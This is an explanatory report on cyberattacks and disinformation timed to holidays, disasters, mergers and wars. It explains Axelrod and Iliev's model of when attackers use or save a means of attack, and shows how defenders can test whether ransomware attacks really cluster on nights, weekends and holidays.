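# Attacks Timed to Moments of Institutional Uncertainty

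## The threat model and the terms it uses

A timed attack is one that an attacker launches when the target is poorly placed to respond, such as over a holiday weekend, in the last days before a vote, after a disaster, or in the first hours of a war. In October 2018, a few weeks after Hurricane Florence struck North Carolina, criminals launched a ransomware attack on the Onslow Water and Sewer Authority, a utility with about 150,000 customers. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The water kept running, but staff had to open accounts and fill service orders by hand. CyberScoop's *Ransomware hits computer networks of North Carolina water utility* reports that the utility believed the hackers had "specifically targeted" it in the wake of the storm.

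A window of uncertainty, or window, is a limited period in which it is unclear what has happened or who decides, or in which fewer people than usual can respond. Attackers use windows for cyber operations and influence operations. A cyber operation is unauthorised access to computer systems in order to spy, steal, extort or disrupt, as in the Onslow attack. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. In both, attackers can do the slow part early through prepositioning, which means breaking into a network and staying quiet, or building up social media accounts with followers, and keeping these for later use. Defenders can also prepare through temporal hardening, which means adding protection or removing exposure for the length of a window rather than all year. Examples are putting extra security staff on call for a long weekend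 and switching off a remote-login service until the following Tuesday.

### Three claims

The threat model consists of three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Attackers can see windows coming, or recognise them quickly once they open.
2. Some attackers hold back an attack, or redirect effort, in order to use a window.
3. The same attack does more harm inside a window than outside it.

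Foresight is the easiest of these to grant, since anyone can look up scheduled events. Attackers may also find windows that the public cannot see. The FBI, in *Ransomware Actors Use Significant Financial Events and Stock Valuation to Facilitate Targeting* (2021), described three publicly traded US companies hit by ransomware during merger talks between March and July 2020. Two of the three were negotiating in private. The attackers may have learned of the talks from inside the networks. One remote-access program that often precedes ransomware searched a victim's systems for words such as "nasdaq" and "10-q", the name of a quarterly financial report. Three companies is a small number, though, and the FBI did not report how many merging companies were not attacked.

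It is harder to establish whether attackers really wait, because waiting leaves few traces. Waiting is also risky, since the defender may find and close the way in. The best official statement is in the same FBI notice, which describes criminals spreading intrusion software widely, then picking ransomware victims from the networks they have entered. An approaching merger or earnings announcement can lead them to choose a particular network, or to "adjust their timeline for extortion where access is established". The FBI called it very likely that criminals use financial events in this way. Its evidence was a handful of incidents and some of the criminals' own messages, including an April 2021 offer by the DarkSide group to tip off traders before publishing a victim's data. Criminals have reasons to boast, so the messages are better evidence that they are interested in the tactic than that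 they use it.

The claim about harm matters most to a defender's budget, because it justifies preparation even if nobody times anything. Let *f* be the share of the year that windows take up, *r* the number of times more often attacks come per day inside windows than outside, and *h* the number of times more harm each attack does there. Windows then account for this share of the year's expected harm:

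*f·r·h* / (*f·r·h* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose that weekends and public holidays make up 30% of the year. If attacks arrive at a steady rate (*r* = 1) but do three times as much harm in these windows (*h* = 3), the windows account for 0.9/1.6, or 56%, of the expected harm. If attackers also strike twice as often in the windows (*r* = 2), the figure is 1.8/2.5, or 72%. The values of *r* and *h* are made up for this example. Because *r* and *h* multiply, a measure that halves *h* halves the expected harm during windows, whatever the attackers intend.

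### Why harm rises inside a window

The most obvious reason for this timing is that fewer staff are on duty. An intruder who has entered one machine needs time to reach the others, and staff can cut that time short by noticing the intrusion and disconnecting machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned in *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021) that striking on a holiday weekend can give attackers a "head start" while support staff are at limited capacity. In a ten-country survey by Semperis (2025), a company that sells security software, 78% of organisations said they cut the staff of their security monitoring centres by half or more on holidays and weekends, and 6% said they left them unstaffed.

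Outside help can shrink at the same time. A funding shutdown that began on 14 February 2026 left CISA with 888 of its 2,341 staff, as SecurityWeek reported in *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026). Two weeks later, with the shutdown still under way, the United States and Israel began striking Iran, a state with its own hackers. According to Good Morning America, CISA had to cancel assessments of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Having staff on duty does not always stop an attack, however. *NC Water Utility Fights Post-Hurricane Ransomware* (Sheridan, 2018) reports that one of Onslow's IT employees was at work at 3 a.m. when the ransomware appeared, and that it spread even though staff began taking the network offline at once.

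Unclear authority also slows the response. Containing an attack may require someone with the authority to shut down a billing system, refuse a ransom or tell the public. Two managements overlap during a merger, and an emergency body may take over from the usual one during a disaster, so staff can lose the first hours finding out who decides. Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director and now an adviser to Semperis, said that mergers create "ambiguity in governance and accountability". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Natural Disasters Can Set the Stage for Cyberattacks* describes a 2018 drill in Houston, a cyberattack during a simulated hurricane, where some of the local, state and federal participants met for the first time. These accounts are testimony, and nobody in them timed the delay.

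The public has its own version of the problem, the information gap, which is the time between an event and the first reliable public account of it. People want to know what happened long before anyone can responsibly tell them, and false accounts are available immediately. After a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a false account of the suspect's identity spread, and days of anti-Muslim and anti-migrant rioting followed. *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), a report by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, examined the legal limits on what police may disclose about a case and found that they "created an information vacuum that allowed disinformation to flourish" (quoted in The Independent, 2025). The harm occurred because rioters acted before an authoritative correction could reach them.

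Filling a data void, a search term for which few good results exist, can take little effort. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), written at Microsoft's search engine Bing and its research arm, describes one that manipulators exploited in November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Almost nobody had searched for the town before, so there was almost nothing to find. Within hours, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit had tied the town and the gunman's name to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists. *Newsweek* then ran a headline reporting that far-right media held Antifa responsible, but search pages cut off the words that attributed the claim to far-right media. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page of results, so a handful of planted items could reach nearly every early searcher.

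An information gap closes when a reliable account appears, while a data void closes when good material fills the search results. Most voids can be harmless until an event sends people searching, but manipulators also steer people towards some of them, such as those around racially loaded phrases about crime, without any breaking news. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages is not enough, because new ones take their place.

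Some decisions cannot wait or cannot be undone. A company in the middle of a sale cannot easily ask the buyer to wait a month, and according to the FBI, attackers choose that moment because the urgency pushes the victim to pay. In March 2020 one group told a victim that, unless it negotiated, they would leak its data to the Nasdaq stock exchange and watch what happened to its shares. Attacks without a ransom can exploit the same pressure. An evacuation order has to go out before the storm lands, whatever state the traffic systems are in. A voter who stays at home because of a false report cannot vote the next day. Outside a window, the people deceived might have had time to check.

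Ordinary faults can hide an attack. In August 2021 more than 500 people took part in a drill in Indiana in which an earthquake struck a city and the water system then failed. Everyone in the scenario blamed the earthquake, but the cause was ransomware. In such a case, repair crews may look for broken pipes while the intruder keeps working. Conversely, a power cut on the first night of a war may look like sabotage, and people running an influence operation can claim an accident as their own success. Repairs bring a further risk. Karen Evans, then the US Energy Department official responsible for cybersecurity and emergency response, told Sobczak (2019), in *Perfect storm tests city*, that people restoring services after a disaster need to be aware of not "introducing more vulnerabilities."

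### Scheduled, unscheduled and attacker-made windows

How much a defender can do depends on how much warning they have, and scheduled windows such as holidays, elections and mergers usually give weeks or months. CISA and the FBI issued their 2021 advisory just before the Labor Day weekend because of the holiday, and said they had no specific intelligence of a planned attack. Before a merger, executives know the date, but secrecy may keep it from the security team, so an intruder reading the executives' email could be better informed than the team is.

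Unscheduled windows vary in how much warning they give. Forecasters can see a hurricane days ahead, an earthquake comes with no warning, and a war may follow weeks of visible tension or none. Attackers are usually just as surprised, which limits who can exploit the first hours. Mostly, only attackers who already have access can mount a cyber operation that quickly. False stories need much less preparation, as Sutherland Springs showed. In *Riot Starter* (2026), Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, counted at least 14 crisis events after Southport in which AI-generated or AI-spread falsehoods added to the confusion.

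An attacker can also make a window by staging a disruption to create confusion. At a 2019 workshop in Charleston, South Carolina, officials worked through a planning exercise in which hackers disabled railway signals ahead of a big storm, and a stopped train blocked an evacuation route. Defenders can't anticipate this kind of disruption from a calendar or forecast, so their only advance warning is any trace the intruder leaves while preparing. Once the disruption begins, it is itself a warning, because an unexplained failure at a critical moment may be cover for something else. There is less evidence for attacker-made windows than for those created by holidays or disasters.

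### Deliberate timing, opportunism and coincidence

An attack may fall inside a window through deliberate timing, opportunism or coincidence. In deliberate timing, the attacker already had the means and chose the moment. In opportunism, the attacker noticed the window after it opened and moved effort towards it. In coincidence, the attack would have happened that day anyway. All three look much the same to the victim, but the useful defences differ.

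| | What tends to give it away | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate timing | Access or accounts that sat unused for a long time, then a launch at the worst hour | Searching for intruders before the window opens; temporal hardening |
| Opportunism | New accounts, sites or scam emails that appear after the event | Fast, reliable public information; removing the profit; temporal hardening |
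| Coincidence | Attacks at the same rate inside and outside windows | Year-round security, and enough people to respond on any date |

Discussions of attack timing usually give too little attention to coincidence. The 2021 advisory listed three damaging attacks on or around US holiday weekends, against an energy company, a meat producer and a supplier of IT management tools. It also reported 2,084 ransomware complaints to the FBI from January through July 2021, close to ten a day. At that rate, a three-day weekend would have about thirty complaints by chance. The three listed attacks were unusually large, which may point to deliberate timing, but a list of examples cannot show that attackers prefer weekends.

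Opportunists need not care about the institution they damage. When a car drove into crowds at Liverpool football club's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell reports that they appeared to be seeking advertising revenue. Such accounts fall outside the strict meaning of an influence operation because they are not trying to change what people believe. Searching for foreign agents would not stop them. Brookings (2026) found the same incentive during the Iran war on X, which pays users according to how many people see their posts.

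A single attack can also mix the categories, and the one on Onslow probably did. The first infection, on 4 October, came from Emotet, a program that opens the way for other malware. Thompson (2018), writing as North Carolina's chief risk officer in *Holiday Season, Hackers, and You!*, listed Emotet as the most common malware in recent alerts to state and local governments, so the hurricane isn't needed to explain the infection. The ransomware launch nine days later, at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, looks deliberately timed, and Thompson thought it "could have been a timed event". But the hour suggests an attacker counting on absent staff, which is a different opportunity from the storm. The public record offers little evidence that Florence drew the attackers, as the utility believes, beyond the utility's own statement.

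A defender facing a particular window can first estimate whether a given attacker would gain by waiting for it, considering what the attacker might lose in the meantime. The defender can then test that estimate by checking whether the dates of past attacks cluster more than chance allows. The next step is to assess elections, disasters and outbreaks of war separately, because they differ in the warning they give and the attackers they draw, and to adjust each assessment for attackers who use AI. The defender can then better judge whether to spend money on finding intruders early, on weekend staff or on getting a reliable statement out within the hour, and prepare accordingly.

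## Estimating whether an attacker would wait

An attacker who already has access to a network can use it today or save it for a better moment. Waiting risks losing that access, but so does using it, because an attack often shows the defender what to fix. Political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this trade-off long before anyone applied it to computers. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should risk a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon that it might need more later. In one illustration, a player pays to keep waiting for a good die roll. On average, acting on any roll earned $7 and holding out for a six lost $3. The best policy, acting on a three or higher, earned $8.25.

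Axelrod and Iliev applied the argument to computer attacks in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They wrote from the attacker's point of view, but a defender can use their results to estimate how high the stakes must be before someone exploits a weakness the defender does not know about.

### The model

The attacker holds a means of attack. It might be a zero-day exploit, which is a way to abuse a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of, or it might be an insider or a stolen password. Time runs in periods, such as years, and the model has five quantities:

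- The stakes, *s*, are how much the attacker gains by acting at a given moment. The attacker knows today's stakes, but only the odds of future ones.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that the means of attack still works next period if the attacker does not use it now.
- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that it still works next period if the attacker does use it now. It is normally lower than *P*.
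- The discount rate, *w*, is what a gain next period is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev used 0.9, so a dollar a year from now counts as 90 cents.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which the attacker acts.

Let *V* be the value of holding the means of attack, and *G(T)* the average gain on the occasions when the attacker acts. Acting brings *G(T)* now, plus the chance of still having the means next period, which is worth *wSV*. Waiting brings only *wPV*. The attacker acts whenever the stakes reach the threshold, which happens with probability Pr(*s* ≥ *T*), so

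*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · (*G(T)* + *wSV*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)) · *wPV*

*V* stands on both sides because an attacker who still has the means next period faces the same choice again. Solving for it gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G(T)* / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w* · (*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold maximizes *V*. Comparing the two choices directly gives a quicker way to find it, because the attacker should act when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. That product is the expected loss from acting, which is the extra risk of losing the means multiplied by what the means is worth. If using it adds no risk (*S* = *P*), the expected loss is zero and the attacker should act at any stakes. Since *w* appears only multiplied by *P* or *S*, an impatient attacker behaves exactly like one whose access will not last.

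### Rolling the die

Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a die, *w* is 0.9, and using the means halves its chance of surviving (*S* = *P*/2). If *P* is 0.8 and the attacker acts on a three or higher, it acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the top of the formula is 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and *V* is 3/0.52, or 5.77. The table gives *V* for every policy, with the best in each column in bold. In the last column the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an example Axelrod and Iliev suggested for international affairs, where the biggest events matter far more than typical ones.

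| Act on a roll of | *P* = 0.3 | *P* = 0.8 | *P* = 0.8, skewed stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | **4.05** | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| 2 or more | 3.96 | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 or more | 3.66 | **5.77** | 19.2 |
| 4 or more | 3.13 | 5.43 | **20.3** |
| 5 or more | 2.37 | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 only | 1.33 | 2.94 | 15.7 |

Waiting is favoured by low stealth, high persistence, and large stakes in rare events. An attacker whose access will probably vanish within the year should accept any payoff. One with durable access should skip the lowest payoffs and, if the stakes are skewed, wait for a payoff of at least 8. Greater stealth lowers the best threshold. With persistence (*P*) fixed at 0.8, the threshold is 3 when stealth (*S*) is 0.1, 2 when *S* is 0.5, and 1 when *S* is 0.7.

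The values in each column also change little near the best one. At *P* = 0.8, acting on a two is worth almost as much to the attacker as waiting for a three, so nobody could predict a real attacker's threshold closely even with perfect numbers. Even the patient attacker in the last column acts in half of all years. Waiting only for the 32 is a mistake, because the means of attack will probably stop working first. An attacker would save a means of attack for a once-in-a-decade crisis only if it were very durable or the crisis were worth far more than any other opportunity.

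An attacker whose stakes never change takes on risk by waiting and gains nothing, so it should attack as soon and for as long as it can. Axelrod and Iliev's example is a criminal who makes money from stolen credit card details, and they thought a terrorist group bent on causing harm might be similar.

### Why a criminal might still wait for Saturday

The argument about criminals holds only if the defender can respond equally well every day. Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2015), in *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments*, identified a common limitation of research on timing games: it assumed that the cost and effectiveness of each side's actions do not change over time. In practice, some defenders are less able to respond at certain times. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), another game-theoretic study, cites a 2014 hijacking during which the Swiss air force stayed on the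 ground because it was outside office hours.

Suppose a ransomware gang is already inside a network, launching the ransomware will reveal the gang (*S* = 0), and each day it stays hidden with probability *p*. Launching on a Saturday is worth *m* times as much as launching on a weekday, because fewer staff are there to stop it. If Saturday is *n* days away, the gang does better by waiting when *pⁿ* · *m* is greater than 1.

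On a Monday, *n* is 5. If the defender has a 5% chance of finding the intruder each day, *p*⁵ is 0.77, and waiting makes sense if Saturday is worth at least 30% more. If the daily chance of discovery is 20%, *p*⁵ falls to 0.33, and Saturday must be worth just over three times as much. By Friday, waiting makes sense even against the more vigilant defender if the weekend is worth 26% more. These values are invented, and only the dates of real attacks can show whether gangs behave this way.

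The example also departs from Axelrod and Iliev's assumption that the attacker does not know when the stakes will be high. Weekends, public holidays and elections are easier to wait for because their dates are known, so the attacker can weigh a specific gain against a known number of days of risk.

### Fitting the model to past attacks

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to three computer operations. The first was Stuxnet, a worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judged its persistence low because it relied on four zero-day exploits, and its stealth comparatively good because it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favour immediate use, which they thought was "apparently just what happened".

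The second was the August 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attributed to Iran and which spread to 30,000 workstations. The attack had poor stealth, which normally favours waiting. They argued that the stakes were high enough for Iran to act at once because it needed to show quickly, at home and abroad, that it was not passive after Stuxnet. Mistakes in the program suggested haste.

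China's everyday cyber espionage was the hardest case to explain, because its stealth was only moderate and the stakes on an ordinary day were not especially high. One proposed explanation is that the Chinese military expected its means of attack to stop working soon. Another is that it expected some careless targets not to notice for years.

Axelrod and Iliev also examined a case outside computing. In September 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals needed to make electronics and cars, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and Japan freed the captain within three days. But other countries then invested in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had acted too early, using a weapon that would have lasted but could be used only once.

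Allan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told The Conversation that the model deserved merit because it fitted past examples well, but that fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody measured stealth, persistence or stakes in any of these cases. Axelrod and Iliev judged them afterwards, knowing when the attack came. Low persistence, good stealth or high stakes can each explain an early attack, so almost any early attack will fit, and they attributed the one case that did not fit to a Chinese mistake. Eerke Boiten similarly complained on a University of Kent blog that the paper never gives the variables values in its case studies or uses the formula for anything, though he still thought the concepts were very useful.

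The Aramco case shows that a judgement made afterwards can miss signs that the attackers chose their timing. *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* (Perlroth, 2012) reports that they struck on a day when more than 55,000 employees had stayed at home to prepare for one of the holiest nights of Ramadan. eWeek's *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company* reports that the malware had the date and time written into it, though the code that checked the date did not work properly. CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), which relies on a former Aramco security adviser's recollections, puts the break-in at some time in mid-2012. The attackers may well have been in a hurry, but they also seem to have chosen the day of the attack.

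Accounts of the damage also differ. Axelrod and Iliev called the effect modest and wrote that cleanup was complete within four days. The adviser told CNNMoney that the company took five months to bring its system back online. If she is right, the holiday may have raised the stakes simply by making the attack more harmful, which is a simpler reason for the timing than Iran's wish to be seen to respond.

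### How long does a means of attack last?

Experts disagree widely about persistence, though it ought to be the easiest quantity to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cited research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which only 3–5% of vulnerabilities were independently rediscovered over three years, and concluded that *P* would be close to 1. A later study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws. They lasted 6.9 years on average, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), though a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half. Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-day exploits, said that in his experience the average was closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.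 Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's dataset was small and may have been unusual.

The disagreement over how long flaws last affects whether an attacker would wait. If flaws expire at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means a yearly persistence of about 0.87, and an average of one year means about 0.37. In the ordinary die game, the best threshold is 3 with the first figure, so the attacker waits, and 1 with the second, so the attacker acts at once. With skewed stakes, the thresholds are 16 and 4.

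Boiten told The Conversation that the model was "far too simplistic" because Stuxnet relied on four flaws and would have failed if Iran had fixed any one of them. The model can account for this by treating the four flaws as a single means of attack with lower persistence. At RAND's average, one flaw has about a 0.87 probability of surviving a year, and four independent flaws have about a 0.56 probability of all surviving. Axelrod and Iliev also called Stuxnet's persistence low.

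Other people had already found two of the flaws. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, unrelated malware was exploiting the Windows shortcut flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine described the printer flaw in April 2009. O Murchu (2010), in *Stuxnet Print Spooler Zero-Day Vulnerability not a Zero-Day at All?*, also concluded from a first review that the printer flaw had been public since 2009. Stuxnet could still use both in 2010 because Microsoft had not fixed them. A flaw stays useful to an attacker until the target closes it, which may be long after somebody publishes it. Persistence therefore depends on the defender as well as on the flaw, and can be far higher at an organisation that installs fixes late.

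Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market for zero-day exploits to lead attackers to use them earlier. When more people search for vulnerabilities, someone else is more likely to find the same one, so an unused exploit has lower persistence. That lowers the threshold of stakes at which using it is better than waiting. Anything else that speeds up the search, including AI, should have the same effect.

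### Stakes that move and defenders who react

Each roll of the die is independent of the last, but the stakes in a crisis carry over from one day to the next. When a hurricane is two days from land or two countries are massing troops, tomorrow's stakes will probably be close to today's, and perhaps higher. Axelrod and Iliev set this aside, although they said it would matter over very short intervals. Axelrod showed in 1979 that a simple threshold is the best rule for models like the die game, but need not be when today's stakes influence tomorrow's. An attacker might hold back even when the stakes are already high, because they are still rising.

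Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, tried to repair this. They objected that "stakes" was too vague to measure, since in a polarised political setting everyone thinks every situation is high-stakes, and that the original model left out losses, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany discovered that its chancellor's phone had been hacked. They replaced the stakes with a gain *G(t)* and a loss *L(t)*, a negative number, both of which can change over time. The value of attacking at time *τ* is then

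*V(τ)* = *P^τ* · *w^τ* · *G(τ)* + Σ *w^t* · ( E[*G(t)*] · *S*^(*t*−*τ*) + E[*L(t)*] · (1 − *S*^(*t*−*τ*)) )

where the sum covers every period after *τ* and E means the expected value. The first term is the gain on the day of the attack, reduced by the risk that the means has already stopped working. In each later period the attacker collects a gain if nobody has discovered the attack, and suffers a loss if somebody has.

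Paulson and Griffin proved that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should attack at once or never. Waiting can be better when the gain is due to rise, as it is before a weekend, or when it changes unpredictably. To model unpredictable changes, they let the gain move up or down by a fixed step each period, with no trend. They simulated 10,000 paths over ten periods, with *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.2 and a constant loss of 1. The best time to attack was usually the last period when the step was 5, and around the first when it was 50.

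That result needs caution because Paulson and Griffin picked the best moment on each path after seeing the whole path, which no attacker can do. The early attacks in the second simulation are therefore those of an attacker with perfect foresight. Attacks came late in the first simulation in large part because an attacker who delays suffers the loss for fewer periods, which is more like a reason not to attack than a reason to wait for a crisis.

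The formula also multiplies only the first day's gain by the chance that the means of attack still works by then. Later gains and losses should be multiplied by the same chance, since a means that has stopped working produces neither. The omission weakens the influence of persistence, which may be why they found that it hardly mattered to the timing of Chinese espionage. When they refitted Stuxnet, they gave it a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8, which made the worm more likely to survive if used than if left alone, although Axelrod and Iliev had defined stealth as the lower of the two probabilities.

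The loss term is the most useful part of the variant for a defender. An attacker who expects retaliation or exposure has a reason to hold back, which the 2014 formula does not represent separately. That reason may weaken once a war has started.

Neither model includes a defender who reacts, and both pairs of researchers said future work should add one. *CyGym* (2025) describes a game with such a defender, who has only probabilities for which zero-day exploit the attacker holds. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender knows which one it is, and both sides may change their strategies. Similarly, if defenders always strengthen their teams for long weekends, attackers could find an ordinary Tuesday more attractive. The original model also leaves out attackers who can create a crisis, because it treats the stakes as something the attacker can't influence.

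### Which weaknesses an attacker would save

The formula is better suited to sorting weaknesses than to calculating a date, for which its inputs are too uncertain. For each weakness, a defender can ask how long it would stay open if nobody used it, whether an attacker could use it twice, and how much more it would be worth during a particular window. The ratings below are judgements that apply the model, not measurements.

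| Means of attack | Persistence | Stealth | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an old system that staff rarely update, for use in sabotage | High | Low | Save it for a crisis |
| Stolen private documents, for publication | High, until they go out of date | Close to zero | Save them for the moment of most attention |
| A flaw for which a fix has just come out | Low | Varies | Use it at once |
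| Quiet reading of an organisation's email | Varies | High | Use it all the time |

The first two rows deserve the most attention before a window opens, but they are easy to neglect because nothing has gone wrong with them yet. Axelrod and Iliev warned against judging one's own vulnerability by what one sees when the stakes are low or moderate. A quiet year could mean that no one has a way in, or that someone has one and is waiting to use it.

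The value of a weakness to an attacker also depends on the event. Axelrod noted in 1979 that a secret about tanks is worth little in an air battle. Similarly, access to an election office's results page is worth far more on the night of the count than during a storm, while access to a water utility's pumps is worth far more during the storm. A defender therefore needs a separate list of valuable weaknesses for each event.

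A defender can make waiting less attractive in two ways. In the skewed die game at *P* = 0.8, the means of attack is worth 20.3. Finding and closing weaknesses faster, so that *P* falls to 0.3, reduces its value to 12.3. Leaving *P* at 0.8 but limiting the damage possible in a crisis, so that the two highest payoffs fall from 16 and 32 to 8 each, reduces it to 9.0. This supports temporal hardening, although the size of the gap depends on the game's invented numbers. Axelrod made a related observation that treaty negotiators can stage a withdrawal to keep the stakes fairly even, so that cheating is never especially advantageous at any one moment. An organisation could do something similar by moving to a new payment system in stages rather than over one weekend.

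Faster detection reduces the value of an intruder's access, but it also lowers the threshold for attacking. An intruder who learns that a search has begun may attack immediately instead of waiting. Defenders are safer searching well before the window, with enough staff on duty to handle an attack that the search sets off.

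## Checking whether attacks really cluster

Ransomware is the best test of whether attackers time their attacks, because it leaves the most dated records. Victims notice it, many of them hire investigators, and the gangs publish lists of the organisations they claim to have attacked. Security companies regularly publish figures based on these records about attacks on nights, weekends and holidays. Most of the figures give the share of attacks that fell in such a period but omit the share of the year it takes up, which readers need to tell whether attacks cluster there or fall there by chance.

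### Working out a rate ratio

The rate ratio is the number of attacks per hour or day inside a window divided by the number per hour or day outside it. To find it, count the attacks inside and outside the window, and work out what share of all time the window covers. If *a* is the window's share of attacks and *f* its share of time,

rate ratio = (*a* / *f*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) / (1 − *f*))

A ratio of 1 means no clustering. A ratio of 2 means attacks come twice as often inside the window as outside, and a ratio of 0.5 means they come half as often.

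According to Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), 52% of attacks came on a weekend or holiday. A country with 11 public holidays that fall on weekdays has 115 such days a year, or 31.5%. The daily attack rate on those days would be about 2.4 times the rate on other days ((0.52 / 0.315) ÷ (0.48 / 0.685)).

The same calculation makes a more famous figure less striking. FireEye, the security company that then owned the investigation firm Mandiant, studied dozens of ransomware cases from 2017 to 2019. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours* reports that attackers launched 49% of them on weekdays after work, 27% at weekends and 24% during working hours. TechSpot's *Ransomware deployments largely take place when IT staffers are off the clock* defines working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. That is 50 of the week's 168 hours, so about 70% of attacks launched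 at random times would fall outside them. The actual share was 76%, which means attacks were only 1.3 times as frequent per hour outside working hours as during them.

Weekends alone show no clustering in the FireEye figures. They make up 28.6% of the week and had 27% of the attacks, a ratio of 0.9. The small excess came entirely from weekday evenings and nights.

The newest figures from investigators show a much stronger preference for the night. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, found that attackers deployed 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours in the victim's local time. With the same 50-hour working week, the ratio is 3.1. But deployments were spread almost evenly over the seven days, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, so the ratio for weekends is again about 1.

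A small number of cases can produce a ratio well above 1 by luck. If *A* attacks fell inside the window and *B* outside, a rough 95% range runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

*k* = e^(1.96 · √(1/*A* + 1/*B*))

If FireEye had 50 cases, 38 of them outside working hours, *k* would be 1.9 and the range would run from 0.7 to 2.6, which is consistent with an even spread. With 100 cases, a split of 88 to 12 like the one Sophos found gives a range from 1.7 to 5.7, which is hard to attribute to chance. The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, but if one gang hits thirty customers of the same supplier in a night, those attacks are closer to one decision than to thirty.

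### Why surveys and investigators disagree about weekends

Semperis and the investigators can both be right only if attacks are far more common on public holidays. The investigators found that about 28% of attacks fall at weekends, so the 11 holidays would have to account for about another 24% to reach Semperis's 52%. An attack would then be roughly ten times as likely on a holiday as on an ordinary day.

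Changes in the survey's results give another reason for doubt. In 2024 Semperis reported that 86% of attacked participants had been targets on a weekend or holiday, which implies a ratio of 13. A year later the ratio was 2.4. Semperis had expanded the survey from four countries to ten, but that does not explain the fall, because the 2025 figures for the original four (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) were between 50% and 56%. Chris Inglis, the Semperis adviser, took the fall as a real drop in holiday and weekend attacks. A change in the question, or in how people understood it, seems more likely than such a large change within a year in when criminals attack.

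Counting victims instead of attacks could make attacks look clustered when they are not. Semperis describes its 52% both as a share of attacks and as a share of attacked respondents, which are the same only if each victim suffered one attack. Suppose attacks come at random, and a respondent answers yes if any of them fell on a weekend or holiday. A victim of one attack would say yes 31.5% of the time, a victim of two attacks 53% of the time, and a victim of five 85% of the time. Repeat victims could therefore produce both of Semperis' figures without any clustering. There is no evidence that they did, but a survey that counts victims cannot rule it out.

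The 2025 survey had 1,500 respondents, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, a column from a privacy professionals' association. Their answers are also subject to memory errors, because people remember an attack that disrupted Christmas better than one on an ordinary Tuesday. Respondents may define "holiday" differently, and a British respondent might apply it to the whole of August.

Investigators work from logs, which are better evidence of dates than recollection, but they see only the cases that reach them. Google's threat analysts warn in *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) that Mandiant's cases are only a sample of ransomware activity worldwide. In the Sophos study, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and organisations of that size are less likely to have anyone monitoring their systems overnight. Investigators could also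 establish when an attack started in only 321 cases over almost three years, partly because so many victims had not kept their logs.

Investigators do not always know whether the attacker chose the hour. FireEye found cases in 2019 in which attackers set the ransomware to run when employees logged on or off, so the start time depended on the victim's working day.

### Alerts and leak sites

Some companies count alerts from their monitoring software. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* reports that the security firm Arctic Wolf found 51% of alerts come after hours and about 15% at weekends, and presents this as evidence that hackers time their attacks. Both shares are lower than they would be if alerts were spread evenly over the week. If "after hours" covers the same 70% of the week, alerts came less than half as often per hour then as during the working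 day. The hourly rate at weekends was also about 0.4 times the weekday rate.

The *ROC Star Report* (2026), which covers a month of detections by Halcyon, another security firm, shows why the base rate has to fit the period. In May 2026, 17.7% of alerts came at weekends. If weekends are taken as the usual two-sevenths of days, the daily alert rate at weekends was 0.54 times the weekday rate. But that May had five full weekends, which made up 32% of its days, so the correct figure is 0.45. Alerts are also a poor measure of attacks, because many of Halcyon's concern ordinary remote-access programs that criminals misuse but IT staff also use, mostly on weekdays.

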